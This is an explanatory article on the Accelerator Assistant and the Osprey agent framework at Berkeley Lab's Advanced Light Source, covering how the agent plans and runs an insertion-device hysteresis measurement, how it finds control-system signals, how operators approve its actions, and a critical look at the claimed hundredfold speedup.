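# Agentic AI at Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source: how it runs experiments and what has been shown

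## The Advanced Light Source and what Berkeley Lab reported

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces X-rays. The US Department of Energy funds it, and scientists from the US and abroad use its light to study subjects such as batteries, proteins and magnetic materials. In February 2026, Berkeley Lab reported that its researchers were using an artificial intelligence system called the Accelerator Assistant at the ALS. An accelerator physicist types a request in ordinary language, and the system finds the relevant signals, retrieves past readings, writes the measurement programs, runs them on the accelerator and plots the results.

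According to the lab, tasks that once took hours of scripting now take minutes, and preparation time fell roughly a hundredfold in "typical" cases. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) reports the hundredfold figure only for one representative task, measuring how certain magnets in the ring affect the size of the electron beam. Researchers at the ALS have since built a second system for one of the X-ray stations, Beamline 5.3.1. Both systems run on Osprey, an open-source framework from Berkeley Lab.

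### How the ring makes X-rays

Electrons moving at almost the speed of light give off radiation when a magnet changes their direction. At the ALS, a linear accelerator and a booster ring accelerate bunches of electrons to full energy and pass them to the storage ring, a vacuum chamber 196.8 metres around. The electrons stay there for hours and complete 1.5 million laps a second, according to the Advanced Light Source's *Inside the ALS* (2021). Two radio-frequency (rf) cavities in the ring replace the energy the electrons lose as light.

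Thirty-six bending magnets keep the electrons on their closed path, and each produces a fan of X-rays. Twelve straight sections between the bends hold insertion devices, which are rows of magnets that make the electrons wiggle from side to side. The light from successive wiggles overlaps and forms a much narrower and brighter beam.

Operators can adjust the gap between the magnets of an insertion device. For the device that feeds Beamline 8.0.1, the Advanced Light Source's *Machine Information* lists a gap of 14 to 45 millimetres and a magnetic field of 0.85 down to 0.10 tesla. Widening the gap weakens the field, which affects the energy of the X-rays, so scientists at that beamline depend on the gap to get the X-rays they want.

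But the same electrons go on to pass through the other devices, so changing the gap for one beamline can alter the electron beam that all the others depend on. In the straight sections, the beam is about 8 micrometres high, much thinner than a hair, and even a slight change in its height can affect how bright the X-rays are. Accelerator physicists want to know how much each device disturbs the beam.

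A beamline carries X-rays from the ring to an experimental station. Mirrors steer and focus them, other optics often select a single wavelength, and detectors at the far end record what happens when the X-rays meet a sample. The Advanced Light Source's beamlines, which number over 40 according to *About the ALS*, all get their X-rays from the same beam of electrons.

### The control system and its signals

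Staff run the accelerator from a control room using the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS), software also used to control many other large scientific machines. Small server programs connect to the hardware, and other programs on the network read from those servers or send them new settings.

They read and set process variables (PVs), also called channels. A PV is one named quantity, such as a temperature or the current in a magnet. The introductory guide to EPICS gives the example "Cavity1:T", the temperature of a cavity in degrees Celsius, which the system refreshes every second and which triggers a minor alarm at 65 degrees. A program can "get" the value of a PV, "put" a new value into it, or "monitor" it and be notified when it changes. Putting a value can move a motor or change a magnet, so it matters more for the machine's safety than getting one. Another program,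 the Archiver Appliance, stores the values over time so that staff can look back at the hours or days before a fault.

The designers of EPICS chose to represent single quantities rather than whole devices. A pump or a power supply appears as several PVs, one for each aspect of it, rather than as one object with a list of properties. The PV names form a flat list, which at the ALS has more than 230,000 entries. Someone who wants the vertical beam size at a particular beamline has to know or find out the exact name that the control system uses for it.

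### Why a new measurement is slow to prepare

Routine operation has ready-made programs. The Accelerator Assistant is for tasks that Hellert and colleagues describe as complex enough to require a custom script but too infrequent for anyone to have built a dedicated tool. For such a task, a physicist has to identify the PVs, check the archive for their normal range of values, and write a script that changes a setting, waits for the hardware to settle and takes a reading. The physicist then has to debug the script and, after the measurement, write another to analyse the data.

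Few people could do all of this from memory. Knowledge of the machine is spread among specialists in accelerator physics, rf systems, magnets, vacuum, diagnostics and controls, and operators often have to call on them for anything unusual. Thorsten Hellert, the staff scientist who leads the work, says in NVIDIA's *AI Copilot Keeps Berkeley's X-Ray Particle Accelerator on Track* that staff can spend a while just looking up the address of a single temperature sensor. (The article is promotional, and NVIDIA makes the processor on which the system can run its models locally.) When something breaks, staff have to do the same kind of searching in a hurry, and nobody may have seen the fault before.

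A mistuned rf parameter or a wrong magnet setting can lose the beam or damage hardware. According to Hellert and colleagues, any interruption of the beam at the ALS typically means at least 30 minutes of downtime, and possibly several hours, with dozens of experiments under way at once. If 40 beamlines are taking data, half an hour without beam means 20 hours of lost measuring time. A script that was quick to prepare but lost the beam could easily waste more time across the facility than it saved the physicist who asked for it. Faster preparation is therefore worthwhile only if the safeguards on the machine stay as strict as they were.

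### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A likely continuation of a question is an answer, and a description of a task for a computer may be followed by working code. The model by itself produces only text and cannot look up today's thermometer reading.

An agent is a language model connected to software tools, which it uses over several steps to carry out a request. Developers describe in the model's input what each tool does and what details it needs. One tool might search for PV names, and another might query the archive. When the model outputs a tool call, an ordinary program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Hellert and colleagues cite two earlier pieces of research behind this method. Toolformer showed that developers can train a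 model to call outside tools, and ReAct alternated reasoning steps with actions. The Accelerator Assistant can use commercial models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or a model running on a computer inside the control-room network.

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) used machine learning before it had agents. By 2021, it had described work in which computers learned to predict fluctuations in beam size and correct them before they occurred. Beamline 5.3.1 already had a program that aligned it automatically. Each of those systems does one job that its designers chose, whereas an agent can take a request that nobody wrote a program for and assemble the steps from its available tools.

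In a workshop notice, Berkeley Lab (2026) defined agentic AI as research systems that "autonomously sense, decide, and act". The lab reports that the Accelerator Assistant at the ALS conducts experiments "autonomously", meaning that it chooses the steps, writes the code and does the analysis. It needs an operator's approval for all write access, which is permission to change a setting on the machine, so it may not move hardware without a person's consent.

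### Experiments on the machine and experiments on samples

The lab's report had the headline "Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments". The Accelerator Assistant carries out machine physics experiments, in which the staff measure the accelerator itself. These differ from the experiments of visiting scientists, who put a sample in the X-rays and record the result. In the published example, the assistant opened and closed the insertion devices and recorded the height of the electron beam.

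The agent at Beamline 5.3.1 prepares X-ray measurements of samples. The beamline uses X-rays of 2.45 to 12 kiloelectronvolts from a bending magnet for scattering, spectroscopy and instrument development. *Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (2026) describes a different difficulty for users from the one in the control room. A visiting scientist may know exactly what to measure but not know this beamline's software, or may have forgotten it since the last visit. The graphical interface covers the standard routines, but anything beyond them requires programming. The agent turns the scientist's request into a sequence of operations that the beamline already offers, and the scientist approves the sequence before it runs.

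The two agents also reach the hardware by different routes. The Accelerator Assistant writes new Python code for each task and runs it against the ring's control system once an operator has approved it. The beamline agent sends its requests to the Bluesky Queue Server rather than directly to EPICS. This software checks predefined beamline procedures and runs them one at a time. Errors in the storage ring can also do more harm, because a bad setting there can stop every group's measurements, while a bad scan at a beamline will usually spoil only one group's. A good record at the beamline would therefore be weak evidence that the control-room system is safe, even though the two share a framework. The hundredfold saving in the control room also doesn't carry over to X-ray work.

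### When the work was published

The first paper on the framework, *Alpha Berkeley* (2025), came out as a preprint in August 2025. Alpha Berkeley was Osprey's original name. The paper already included a deployment at the ALS and a tutorial example about monitoring a wind farm. On 21 September, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) posted the preprint on the accelerator experiment, *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments*. Five days later, Hellert (2025) spoke about the ALS agents at a conference in Chicago, under the title *Agentic Systems in Accelerator Control and Optimization*. Another paper on the same control-room deployment, *Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source*, went to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that year.

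The journal version of the accelerator paper, dated 16 January 2026, appeared in *Physical Review Research*. *APL Machine Learning* published the Osprey paper in February.

Berkeley Lab's news report is undated, but other items from the lab indicate that it appeared in the first half of February 2026. Berkeley Lab's *Director's Corner* (2026), which introduces the accelerator division's first newsletter of the year, calls the work "recently published" and says the workshop of 21 and 22 January took place the month before. The division's news list, which apparently runs from newest to oldest, places the report between an article of 2 February and a notice of 16 February.

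The *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation* received the beamline paper on 22 June 2026, accepted it on 30 July and put it online on 1 September. By then the accelerator experiment had been public for almost a year.

Neither agent had a beam to work with that month. The ALS shut down in early July for the rest of 2026, while crews replace the switch station through which all the accelerator's power comes, and the Advanced Light Source (2026) expects beam again in late January 2027. A longer closure will follow, no earlier than October 2027 and for at least two years, during which a new storage ring will take the place of the one on which the Accelerator Assistant made its measurement. Berkeley Lab plans to use Osprey on the new ring as well, and is extending it to other accelerators, according to the October 2026 announcement Berkeley Lab's *Super Intelligence for Particle Accelerators Gets Another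 Boost*. ("Super Intelligence" is the Department of Energy's term there for what is commonly called artificial intelligence.)

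## An accelerator measurement run from one written request

An operator started the published demonstration by typing a four-sentence request, which is printed in full in *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025). The operator asked the Accelerator Assistant to find each insertion device's smallest and largest gap over the last three days, then write a script to move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back while recording the vertical size of the electron beam at Beamline 3.1. The request specified 30 points across each range, a five-second wait after each new setting so that the device could settle, and five readings of the beam size at 5 Hz. The operator also asked for a plot of beam size against gap.

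The request already contained most of an experimental design, because the operator had decided what to vary, how finely, how long to wait and what to measure. The system had to find the signals, get the limits from the archive and write the code. *Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source* calls the request a single "high-level prompt", but it was less high-level about the physics than about the programming. An operator who didn't know that the devices need time to settle might have got worse data from the same system.

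The operator also did not specify some details, such as whether to move the devices one at a time, where to leave them at the end, and what to do if one stopped responding halfway.

### Why a physicist would look for hysteresis

A system shows hysteresis when its response depends on its past as well as on its present setting. An iron magnet, for example, can have a different field at the same current depending on whether the current was rising or falling, because iron stays slightly magnetized after the current falls. Play in gears can have a similar effect on a moving part. The physicist wanted to know whether the beam has the same height at a gap of, say, 30 millimetres when the gap is closing as when it is opening. If it does, the curves for the two directions coincide; otherwise they form a loop.

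Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues call the measurement practically important but don't say why. One likely reason is the way the ALS corrects for its insertion devices. Small errors in these devices' magnetic fields mix some of the beam's sideways motion into its vertical motion, so changing a device's gap alters the beam's height but hardly its width. *Application of deep learning methods for beam size control during user operation* (Hellert, Ford and colleagues, 2024) describes how physicists measure each device separately and record in a lookup table which changes to other magnets cancel the disturbance. The control system then applies the correction listed for the current setting.

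A table of this kind has one entry for each setting, so it works only if the beam responds to a given gap in the same way however the device reached it. In 2023 the ALS added a neural network, an improved version of the learned beam-size correction mentioned earlier, to remove the disturbances that the tables miss. The network's inputs are also only the current device settings, not the direction from which the devices reached them.

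Users notice when the corrections fall short. Leemann, Liu and colleagues (2019) report a test in *Demonstration of Machine Learning-Based Model-Independent Stabilization of Source Properties* in which the beam's vertical size varied by 7.5 micrometres, or 15%, from smallest to largest while an earlier neural network was switched off. Hellert, Ford and colleagues report in *Overview of Machine Learning Based Beam Size Control During User Operation* that a 10% change in vertical size changes the intensity at one X-ray microscope by about 9%. The microscope builds up its image over several minutes, so the changes appear as bands across it.

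These heights all come from Beamline 3.1, a diagnostic beamline where staff use the X-rays to measure the electron beam. The beam's height varies around the ring, and the target there is 42.5 micrometres, much more than in the straight sections.

Hellert, Ford and colleagues had already found some hysteresis in the beam's height when they varied the correction magnets up and down. The loop was 0.15 micrometres wide on average, and they neglected it because the measurement noise was about 0.3 micrometres. That test didn't cover the gaps of the insertion devices.

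### Six stages and three programs

The Accelerator Assistant divided the request into six stages:

1. A small, fast language model turned "last three days" into a start and an end date.
2. The system searched for the PVs that hold the gaps and the vertical beam size at Beamline 3.1.
3. It fetched three days of gap readings from the archive.
4. It wrote and ran a Python program that found the smallest and largest gap for each device.
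5. It wrote and ran a second program, which moved the gaps and recorded the beam size.
6. It wrote and ran a third program, which plotted the results.

*Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source* puts the search for PVs before the dates, but the order makes no difference because neither needs the other's output. The archive query needs both, and each stage after it depends on the one before.

The system listed the steps in a plan before it ran any of them, and the operator approved the plan. Only the second program had to change settings on the accelerator. The other two worked on data the system had already collected.

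The second program used the numbers from the first as the limits of the sweep. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) presents this chaining as the distinctive part of the example, because the system put the steps together for this request rather than filling in a fixed template.

Taking the limits from the archive also keeps each device within its recent range, which helps because the extremes can be risky. During an earlier series of sweeps at the ALS, the insulation on a correction coil turned out to be damaged, and its power supply tripped when the device reached certain extreme gaps.

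Three days is a short window, though, because a device that had stayed at one gap throughout would have had no range to sweep. For their own sweeps, Hellert, Ford and colleagues drew on two years of records so that the settings would represent normal use.

### No significant hysteresis

The system produced a plot for each device, and the plots showed no significant hysteresis. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues published one plot as an example. They describe the result as expected, so the experiment served more to demonstrate the method than to learn something new about the ring.

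*Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source* presents the plot as validation of both the physics measurement and the agent's work, but the plot is fairly weak evidence for the agent's work. The two curves would also have overlapped if the script had read a signal that doesn't respond to the gap. Knowing the answer in advance would have helped the team catch a script that found a false loop, but not one that missed a real loop. A stronger test would be to repeat the sweep with a script written by a physicist, or to have the agent measure something with a known loop, such as the correction magnets, but the paper reports neither.

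They also don't say how large a loop would have counted as significant. The noise of 0.3 micrometres allows a rough estimate of what the measurement could detect. If the errors in the readings are independent, averaging five of them reduces the noise to about 0.13 micrometres. The difference between the two directions at a single gap is then uncertain by about 0.19 micrometres, and the average difference over 30 gaps by less than 0.04. Averaging the data from one device could therefore probably have revealed a loop as wide as the one in the correction magnets, but a person looking at the plot might easily have missed it.

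Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc also take the same plot as confirmation that the machine was behaving correctly, because the beam size stayed stable "across the full gap range". That range covers the gaps from the previous three days and may be narrower than the device's full range.

The paper does not report whether the usual corrections were on during the sweep. A lookup table applies the same correction in both directions, so it would flatten the curve but leave any loop. The neural network could also hide part of a loop, because it keeps retraining on roughly the last two minutes of measurements and each direction of the sweep lasted about three minutes.

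Finally, the request covered only the gaps. Some ALS devices are elliptically polarizing undulators, whose rows of magnets also slide lengthwise to change the polarization of the X-rays. The experiment did not measure how this sliding affects the beam.

### An hour of measuring

At each point, the script had to wait five seconds and then take five readings over about one second. Thirty points take about three minutes, and going back through them takes another three, so each device needs about six minutes and yields 300 readings.

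Moving the gap adds little time to this. Leemann and colleagues give 4 millimetres a second as a typical gap speed during experiments. The device that feeds Beamline 8.0.1 has a range of 31 millimetres, so moving there and back would take about 16 seconds in total. Each step would be about a millimetre, short enough to fit within the five-second wait.

Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues put the whole measurement at about an hour, which would be enough time for ten devices, one after another. Leemann and colleagues plotted the gaps of ten insertion devices at the ALS in 2019, so an hour is plausible if the number of devices is still about the same. A script that moved all the devices together would have finished in about six minutes, but nobody could have told which device caused a change in the beam.

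The agent can't shorten this hour without changing the experiment, because the operator's request fixed the number of points and the waiting time. Visiting scientists can't count on steady X-rays while the gaps are moving. Hellert, Ford and colleagues did their sweeps in shifts reserved for accelerator physics, which they describe as valuable and limited.

### What became a hundred times faster

The time saved was in preparing the scripts. According to Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, even an expert would typically need several hours to write and debug them by hand, but with the agent it took a few minutes. They call this a speed-up of about a hundredfold.

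Berkeley Lab's *AI for Smarter, More Powerful, More Efficient Particle Accelerators* (2026) describes the speedup the same way, saying the system "set up the experiment 100 times faster than humans alone". In an interview with NVIDIA, Hellert also cited "two orders of magnitude for such a prompt".

"Several hours" and "a few minutes" are imprecise, so the ratio depends a lot on the values chosen. Going from five hours to three minutes is exactly a hundredfold reduction. The gain for the whole job is much smaller, because the scan takes an hour either way. The table shows illustrative values, and the last column includes that hour.

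| Preparation by hand | Preparation with the agent | Speed-up of the preparation | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5 minutes | 24 times | 2.8 times |
| 5 hours | 3 minutes | 100 times | 5.7 times |
| 8 hours | 3 minutes | 160 times | 8.6 times |

If preparing by hand takes five hours, the agent cuts the whole job from six hours to 63 minutes. That is about six times faster, not a hundred times, and even instant preparation could not make it more than six times faster. The agent still saves nearly five hours of an expert's time on one measurement.

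The estimate for manual work is the least certain part of the comparison. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc didn't time a person doing the same task. They first write that an expert would need "a couple of hours" to find the variables, retrieve the data and write the scripts. Later they write that the procedure would take several hours "to prepare and complete manually", which seems to include the scan. If two hours is closer to the truth, the preparation became perhaps 24 to 40 times faster.

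An expert at the ALS might also have had existing code to start from. For the neural network, Hellert, Ford and colleagues had written a script that moved the insertion devices automatically for 12 hours while the archive recorded the beam size at Beamline 3.1. Three of the five people behind the agent experiment (Hellert, Simon Leemann and Marco Venturini) had worked on that project. The earlier script didn't make the same measurement, but anyone who adapted it would have had the right PVs and a working way to move the gaps.

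It is unclear whether the agent's few minutes include the time an operator spent reading the code. A script that will move every insertion device in the ring deserves a careful check. If the agent took three minutes and the review another fifteen, the preparation would be about 17 times faster instead of 100, and the whole job 4.6 times faster instead of 5.7. A physicist might also want a colleague to check a script written by hand, which would add time to the manual preparation. The paper gives no review time for either.

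They also don't report repeated trials or a failure rate. If the agent sometimes picks a wrong signal or writes a script that doesn't run, a successful measurement takes longer on average than the one they describe. The hardware can also fail. During the 12-hour sweeps, the amplifiers that drive the insertion devices often tripped, and at times a device stood still for several hours before an operator noticed. Hellert, Ford and colleagues put short pauses into their script to reduce the strain and added alarms that operators could hear. The agent's scan was shorter and had a wait at every step, so it was probably easier on the amplifiers, but a single successful run is little evidence of how often such a scan would fail.

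Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues chose this measurement as "an ideal proving ground" because it is too rare to have its own software. The comparison therefore comes from the kind of work that takes longest to prepare by hand. An agent would save almost no preparation time on a routine measurement with a ready-made program.

Faster preparation shortens the whole job less when the measurement itself takes a long time. Leemann and colleagues report that recording the lookup table for a typical elliptically polarizing undulator took an eight-hour shift. If that measurement also needed five hours of preparation by hand, an agent that did the preparation in three minutes would make the whole job only about 1.6 times faster. Searching the archive after a fault involves no scan, so the whole job would speed up by nearly as much as the preparation.

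## Turning a request into a plan

The six-stage plan for the insertion-device measurement came from the original version of Osprey, which wrote out every step before running any. In May 2026, Osprey's developers reported that they had replaced this planner with a general-purpose coding agent. Operators still approve changes to the machine, but they may no longer see a plan of the whole procedure first.

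### From a conversation to a task

A request often makes sense only together with the conversation before it. For example, an operator who has just plotted Monday's beam size might type "now do the same for Tuesday". The original Osprey therefore first had a language model rewrite the conversation as one self-contained task. According to Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, the model removed repetition and identified requirements the user had only implied. It could also use the user's saved notes, documentation and accelerator databases, which help with local terms such as "ID gap".

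The later steps worked mainly from this rewritten task, so a mistake in it could affect all of them. For example, if the model had dropped the five-second wait from the insertion-device request, the plan could have looked sensible and still produced bad data. The task was written in ordinary language, so a person could at least compare it with the original request.

### Choosing the capabilities

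Osprey then had to choose among its capabilities, the predefined operations it can use, such as fetching archived data. Each capability comes with instructions for the language model, which have to be detailed because a general model has learned little about any particular accelerator. If the planner received the instructions for every capability, its input would grow with each one added, and language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

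Osprey avoided this by using a separate language model call to classify each capability as relevant to the task or not. Each call included a few examples for that capability. The calls did not depend on each other, so they could run at the same time. The planner received instructions only for the relevant capabilities.

With 40 capabilities, Osprey would make 40 short calls so that the planner could read the instructions for perhaps six. If the model wrongly rejects a needed capability, the planner can't use it and has to work around the gap or fail. Wrongly judging a capability relevant only makes the planner's input a little longer.

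### An execution plan and its dependencies

A single model call then produced the whole execution plan. Osprey's *Orchestrator Planning* lists the parts of each step: the capability to run, its objective, the expected output, a criterion for success, a name for the stored result, and the names of any earlier results it needed. These names record which steps depend on others. In a two-step example, the first step gets the weather for San Francisco and stores it as "weather_data", and the second step, which writes the answer, lists "weather_data" as its input.

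Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc give a longer example with simulated data from a wind farm. A user asks which turbines performed below industry standards in the past two weeks and which of those need maintenance soonest. The table shows the plan and what each step produced.

| Step | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work out the dates | "Past two weeks" | 26 July to 9 August 2025 |
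| 2. Fetch turbine data | The dates | 1,680 readings |
| 3. Fetch weather data | The dates | 336 wind-speed measurements |
| 4. Look up the standards | The documentation | Efficiency thresholds, with maintenance below 75% |
| 5. Analyse performance | Turbine readings, wind speeds and thresholds | Turbines ranked by efficiency |
| 6. Write the answer | The ranking and the thresholds | A maintenance report |

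The user hadn't mentioned the weather, but the planner added it because a turbine's output depends on the wind, and two calm weeks could make a healthy turbine look faulty. Someone who knows wind farms could notice missing weather data much more easily in a plan than in a finished ranking.

Before the plan ran, an ordinary program checked that every capability in it existed and that every input referred to an available result. If the model had invented a capability, Osprey chose capabilities again, with the error added to the model's input. If the plan had no final step to answer the user, the program added one. These checks catch plans that cannot run, but they don't test whether a plan measures the right thing.

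An operator could check for that kind of mistake by turning on plan review with a typed command. Osprey would then stop, show the plan and wait for the operator to approve, edit or reject its steps. It ran the approved version without having the model generate a new one. Plan review was optional, but the ALS required operator approval for all write access, as Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues report.

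The plan didn't contain the Python code, because Osprey wrote each program only when it reached that step. The limits of the insertion-device sweep were also unknown until the archive data arrived. An operator who approved the plan agreed to a sweep of the gaps but would have to read the script to see how far each device would move.

### Planning ahead or one step at a time

An agent that follows the ReAct method chooses one action, looks at the result and then chooses the next, without writing a full plan. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc argue that such an agent can lose track of the goal in a long task, call tools in a poor order or miss a dependency. An early error can affect everything after it, and a person has few natural opportunities to step in before the agent does something with serious consequences.

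Planning the whole procedure first lets the operator see every step before anything moves. It also takes fewer model calls, since one call can plan six steps, while a ReAct agent needs at least one call for each.

The drawback is that the model writes the plan before there are any results. Suppose the archive showed that an insertion device had stayed at one gap for all three days. A ReAct agent could notice this and search a longer period, but a fixed plan would go on to the sweep with no range to cover, unless the program for that step detected the problem or failed with an error.

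An optional ReAct mode was later added to the original design. Osprey's *Orchestration Architecture* recommends full plans for tasks with known steps, and ReAct for exploratory work such as "investigate this issue". Finding the cause of a fault is exploratory work, and it is one of the main jobs the ALS team wants an agent to do. The planner was therefore probably better suited to the published measurement than to much control-room troubleshooting.

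In ReAct mode, where Osprey works one step at a time, it could still ask the operator for approval before each step. However, the operator would be approving the early steps without knowing what the later ones would be.

Even the default design used a ReAct-style agent, with a small set of permitted lookups, to search for PVs, because it had to explore the database to find the right names. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc don't report testing both methods on the same requests, so their case for full plans rests on reasoning about the design rather than measured results.

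### When a step failed

Osprey's developers built the original version on LangGraph, an open-source agent library that can save checkpoints, which are copies of a run's state, including the plan and the results so far. Osprey could therefore pause while an operator read a script, then continue without repeating the earlier steps. But a checkpoint restores only the software's record of the run, so a magnet that has already moved stays where it is.

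When a step failed, the response depended on the type of error. Osprey's *Error Handling* gives these rules:

- After a network timeout, Osprey repeated the step up to three times by default, waiting 1 second, then 1.5, then 2.25.
- If a step lacked an input it needed, the planner could write a new plan.
- If the selected capabilities were wrong for the task, Osprey chose them again.
- After a critical error, such as an invalid configuration, it stopped and gave the user an explanation.

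Osprey's *Recovery Coordination* also limits the number of new plans and new selections, so a task that could not succeed would eventually stop. With plan review on, the operator would see a rewritten plan before it ran, as with the original.

These rules work only if the software detects an error. If the search picked the wrong PV and the archive returned plausible numbers for it, no step would fail and the plan would continue.

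### The January 2026 workshop

While the journal papers were coming out, the field was discussing whether laboratories should build this kind of software themselves. Berkeley Lab's January workshop on agents for scientific facilities had about 100 participants from the US national laboratories and Europe. The workshop's report, *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026), recommends that the Department of Energy leave general-purpose agent frameworks to industry, and that laboratories adopt those frameworks and add the parts specific to their own work. It gives Osprey as an example of such an added layer.

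The participants also agreed on a "co-pilot" pattern, in which an agent recommends actions and a person approves the consequential ones. They recommended giving an agent read-only access by default and no more authority than its user has, and strictly separating planning from execution. For shared computing systems, they wanted agents to submit a plan for human approval before acting, much as the original Osprey could.

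They rated accelerators' current readiness for agents as low, because operators struggle to find the relevant signals, logs and procedures across scattered systems. Their measures of success for accelerators include less downtime and faster recovery from faults. The ALS has published a saving in preparation time, which is easier to show but doesn't establish that downtime fell or that recovery became faster.

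The report also argues that facilities will change how they work only for large gains, of around tenfold. The speedup in preparing the insertion-device measurement is well above that threshold if the hundredfold figure is right, but the speedup for the whole job, perhaps sixfold, is below it.

The participants considered the loss of manual skills the most serious structural risk. If operators stop preparing measurements themselves, they may recover more slowly when the agent fails, so the report recommends training and regular drills. It also warns that one widely publicized failure could destroy trust in these systems.

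### The 2026 redesign

At the IPAC'26 accelerator conference in May 2026, Hellert, Martino and colleagues reported in *Status of Osprey* that they had replaced their in-house software for extracting tasks, selecting capabilities and writing plans with a general-purpose coding agent. Such agents can read files and run commands, and companies developed them mainly to help programmers. Osprey currently uses Anthropic's Claude Code, and its developers are evaluating alternatives.

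The facility keeps control of the operator's interface, the safety checks, the tools and the connections to hardware. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, which should make it easier to replace Claude Code later. Subagents, which are separate runs of a language model with their own inputs, search for PVs and old logbook entries. Only their answers need to return to the main conversation, which keeps the main agent's input short. The old yes-or-no calls also served this purpose.

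Hellert, Martino and colleagues say they made the change because coding agents evolve significantly within weeks, and a small accelerator team can't keep its own agent up to date. A commercial agent lacks the facility's safety rules, hardware connections and local knowledge, so the team decided to focus on those.

They also say that the new design follows the workshop's recommendations. The workshop was not independent of Osprey, so its recommendations are weaker support than an independent workshop's would be. Reichel (2026) reports that Thorsten Hellert chaired its organizing committee, and Hellert is also the first author of both the workshop report and the IPAC paper. Eno Reyes, a co-founder of Factory AI, which makes software-development agents, gave the opening talk and co-wrote the report. The argument about maintenance is still a good one, and it doesn't depend on the workshop's endorsement.

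Relying on an outside product also means that a new version of the agent may handle the same request differently, so a successful test of one version is weaker evidence of how the next will behave. The team therefore keeps the safety checks outside the agent, where an update to Claude Code should not change them. This protects the hardware better than it protects the quality of a measurement, since a harmless script can still record the wrong signal.

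### Reviewing actions instead of plans

The current documentation describes operators approving individual actions, with no separate step for approving a whole plan. In an example from Osprey's *Architecture Overview*, an operator asks to raise the current in a steering magnet by 0.5 amperes. A subagent finds the PV, and the main agent reads its present value of 1.2 amperes and requests a change to 1.7. After automatic checks, the operator sees the PV's name and the exact value, and approves or rejects the change. The agent works one step at a time, as in ReAct.

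The facility can set each tool to ask for approval every time, to let Claude decide whether to ask, or never to ask. In the project's README, however, Hellert and colleagues describe human approval as mandatory for every hardware write. To guarantee this, a facility would have to require approval every time for any tool that can change the machine.

For a single change, this request is more useful to the operator than an entry in a plan, because it contains the actual number. Separate requests work less well for a long procedure. The insertion-device scan set 60 gaps for each device, so ten devices would need 600 approvals. The agent can instead put the scan into a Python script, which the operator reviews once. The script shows everything that will move, but not necessarily what the agent will do before or after the script runs.

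Operators could still ask for a plan. Anthropic's documentation describes a plan mode for Claude Code and a manual mode in which the user reviews every action. But neither the architecture page nor Osprey's *Hello World Tutorial* lists a plan as a required step. Osprey's *How-To Guides* also cover runs started by a timer or an outside event without an operator session, when there may be nobody present to read a plan.

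Staff can reconstruct a run afterwards. Osprey's *Use the Web Terminal* describes a log of every tool call, which they can filter by tool, time or error, and a timeline of what each subagent did. This may be a more accurate record than the old plan because it shows what happened. It can help staff explain a mistake after it happens, but not prevent it.

The published insertion-device result, including the hundredfold saving, came from the original design. The original paper on the measurement describes the old sequence of task extraction, capability selection and planning. Hellert, Martino and colleagues restate the result in their paper on the redesign, where a reader could easily mistake it for the new agent's. The new agent may do as well or better, but the IPAC paper doesn't report repeating the measurement, and nobody can repeat it during the current shutdown.

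### Where the language model runs

Under both designs, a facility can choose which language model to use and where to run it. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues describe two options at the ALS. The program Ollama can run a model inside the control-room network, on a computer with an H100, a powerful NVIDIA processor for AI. Requests can also go through CBorg, a gateway managed by Berkeley Lab, to outside providers' commercial models.

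The outside route gives access to the most capable models, while a local model has to fit on the facility's own hardware. A common version of the H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for about 40 billion model parameters at two bytes each, with nothing left for working data. Compression or more processors would allow a larger model, but many of the best commercial models aren't available to download.

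Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues list low delay as an advantage of running a model locally. The insertion-device request took at least a dozen model calls: one for the task, one for the plan, one for the dates and three for each of the three programs, plus those for selecting capabilities and finding PVs. If sending calls to an outside model added half a second to each of those twelve, the total delay would be about six seconds, which hardly matters when preparation takes a few minutes. A slow local model could easily add more delay than that.

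Confidentiality is a stronger reason to run the model locally. A request to an outside provider may contain PV names, archived readings, internal documentation or code that controls the accelerator. The lab can send these requests through one managed route, CBorg, but the provider still receives their contents. The workshop report lists vendor and privacy restrictions among the factors that shape how facilities use agents, and recommends commercial services only where security permits.

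The outside route also stops working if the internet connection, the gateway or the provider fails. This could leave operators without the agent during a fault, when they may need it most. A local model avoids that dependence, but the facility has to maintain the computer and update the model itself.

Osprey can still use local models after the move to Claude Code, because the model is set separately from the agent. Hellert, Martino and colleagues say that Osprey supports more than ten providers. Osprey's *Configure LLM Providers* includes CBorg as well as Ollama and vLLM, two programs for running models locally. If a model does not use Anthropic's message format, Osprey can start a small program that translates between that format and the model's own.

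Other models can be connected, but they may not work as well. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues don't report which model they used for the insertion-device measurement, or compare a local model with an outside one on the same request. A facility that must keep its data inside its own network would need to run that comparison before expecting a similar saving.

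## Finding the right signals in the control system

The operator who requested the insertion-device measurement wrote "ID gap" and "vertical beam size", but EPICS accepts only exact PV names. Before the Accelerator Assistant could query the archive or write a script, it had to work out which of the ALS's more than 230,000 PVs the operator meant. Its developers call this step channel finding. In their first attempt, an agent searched the facility's database of PVs directly, which was too slow and expensive for routine use. The current version searches a smaller, better organized list and averaged 93% accuracy in a test.

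### Why the names are hard to match

Osprey's *Part 2*, a tutorial on building a channel finder, gives "SR01C___DCCT1_AM00" as an example address for the beam current. DCCT stands for DC current transformer, the instrument that measures the current. The address contains neither "beam" nor "current", so a plain text search for those words would miss it.

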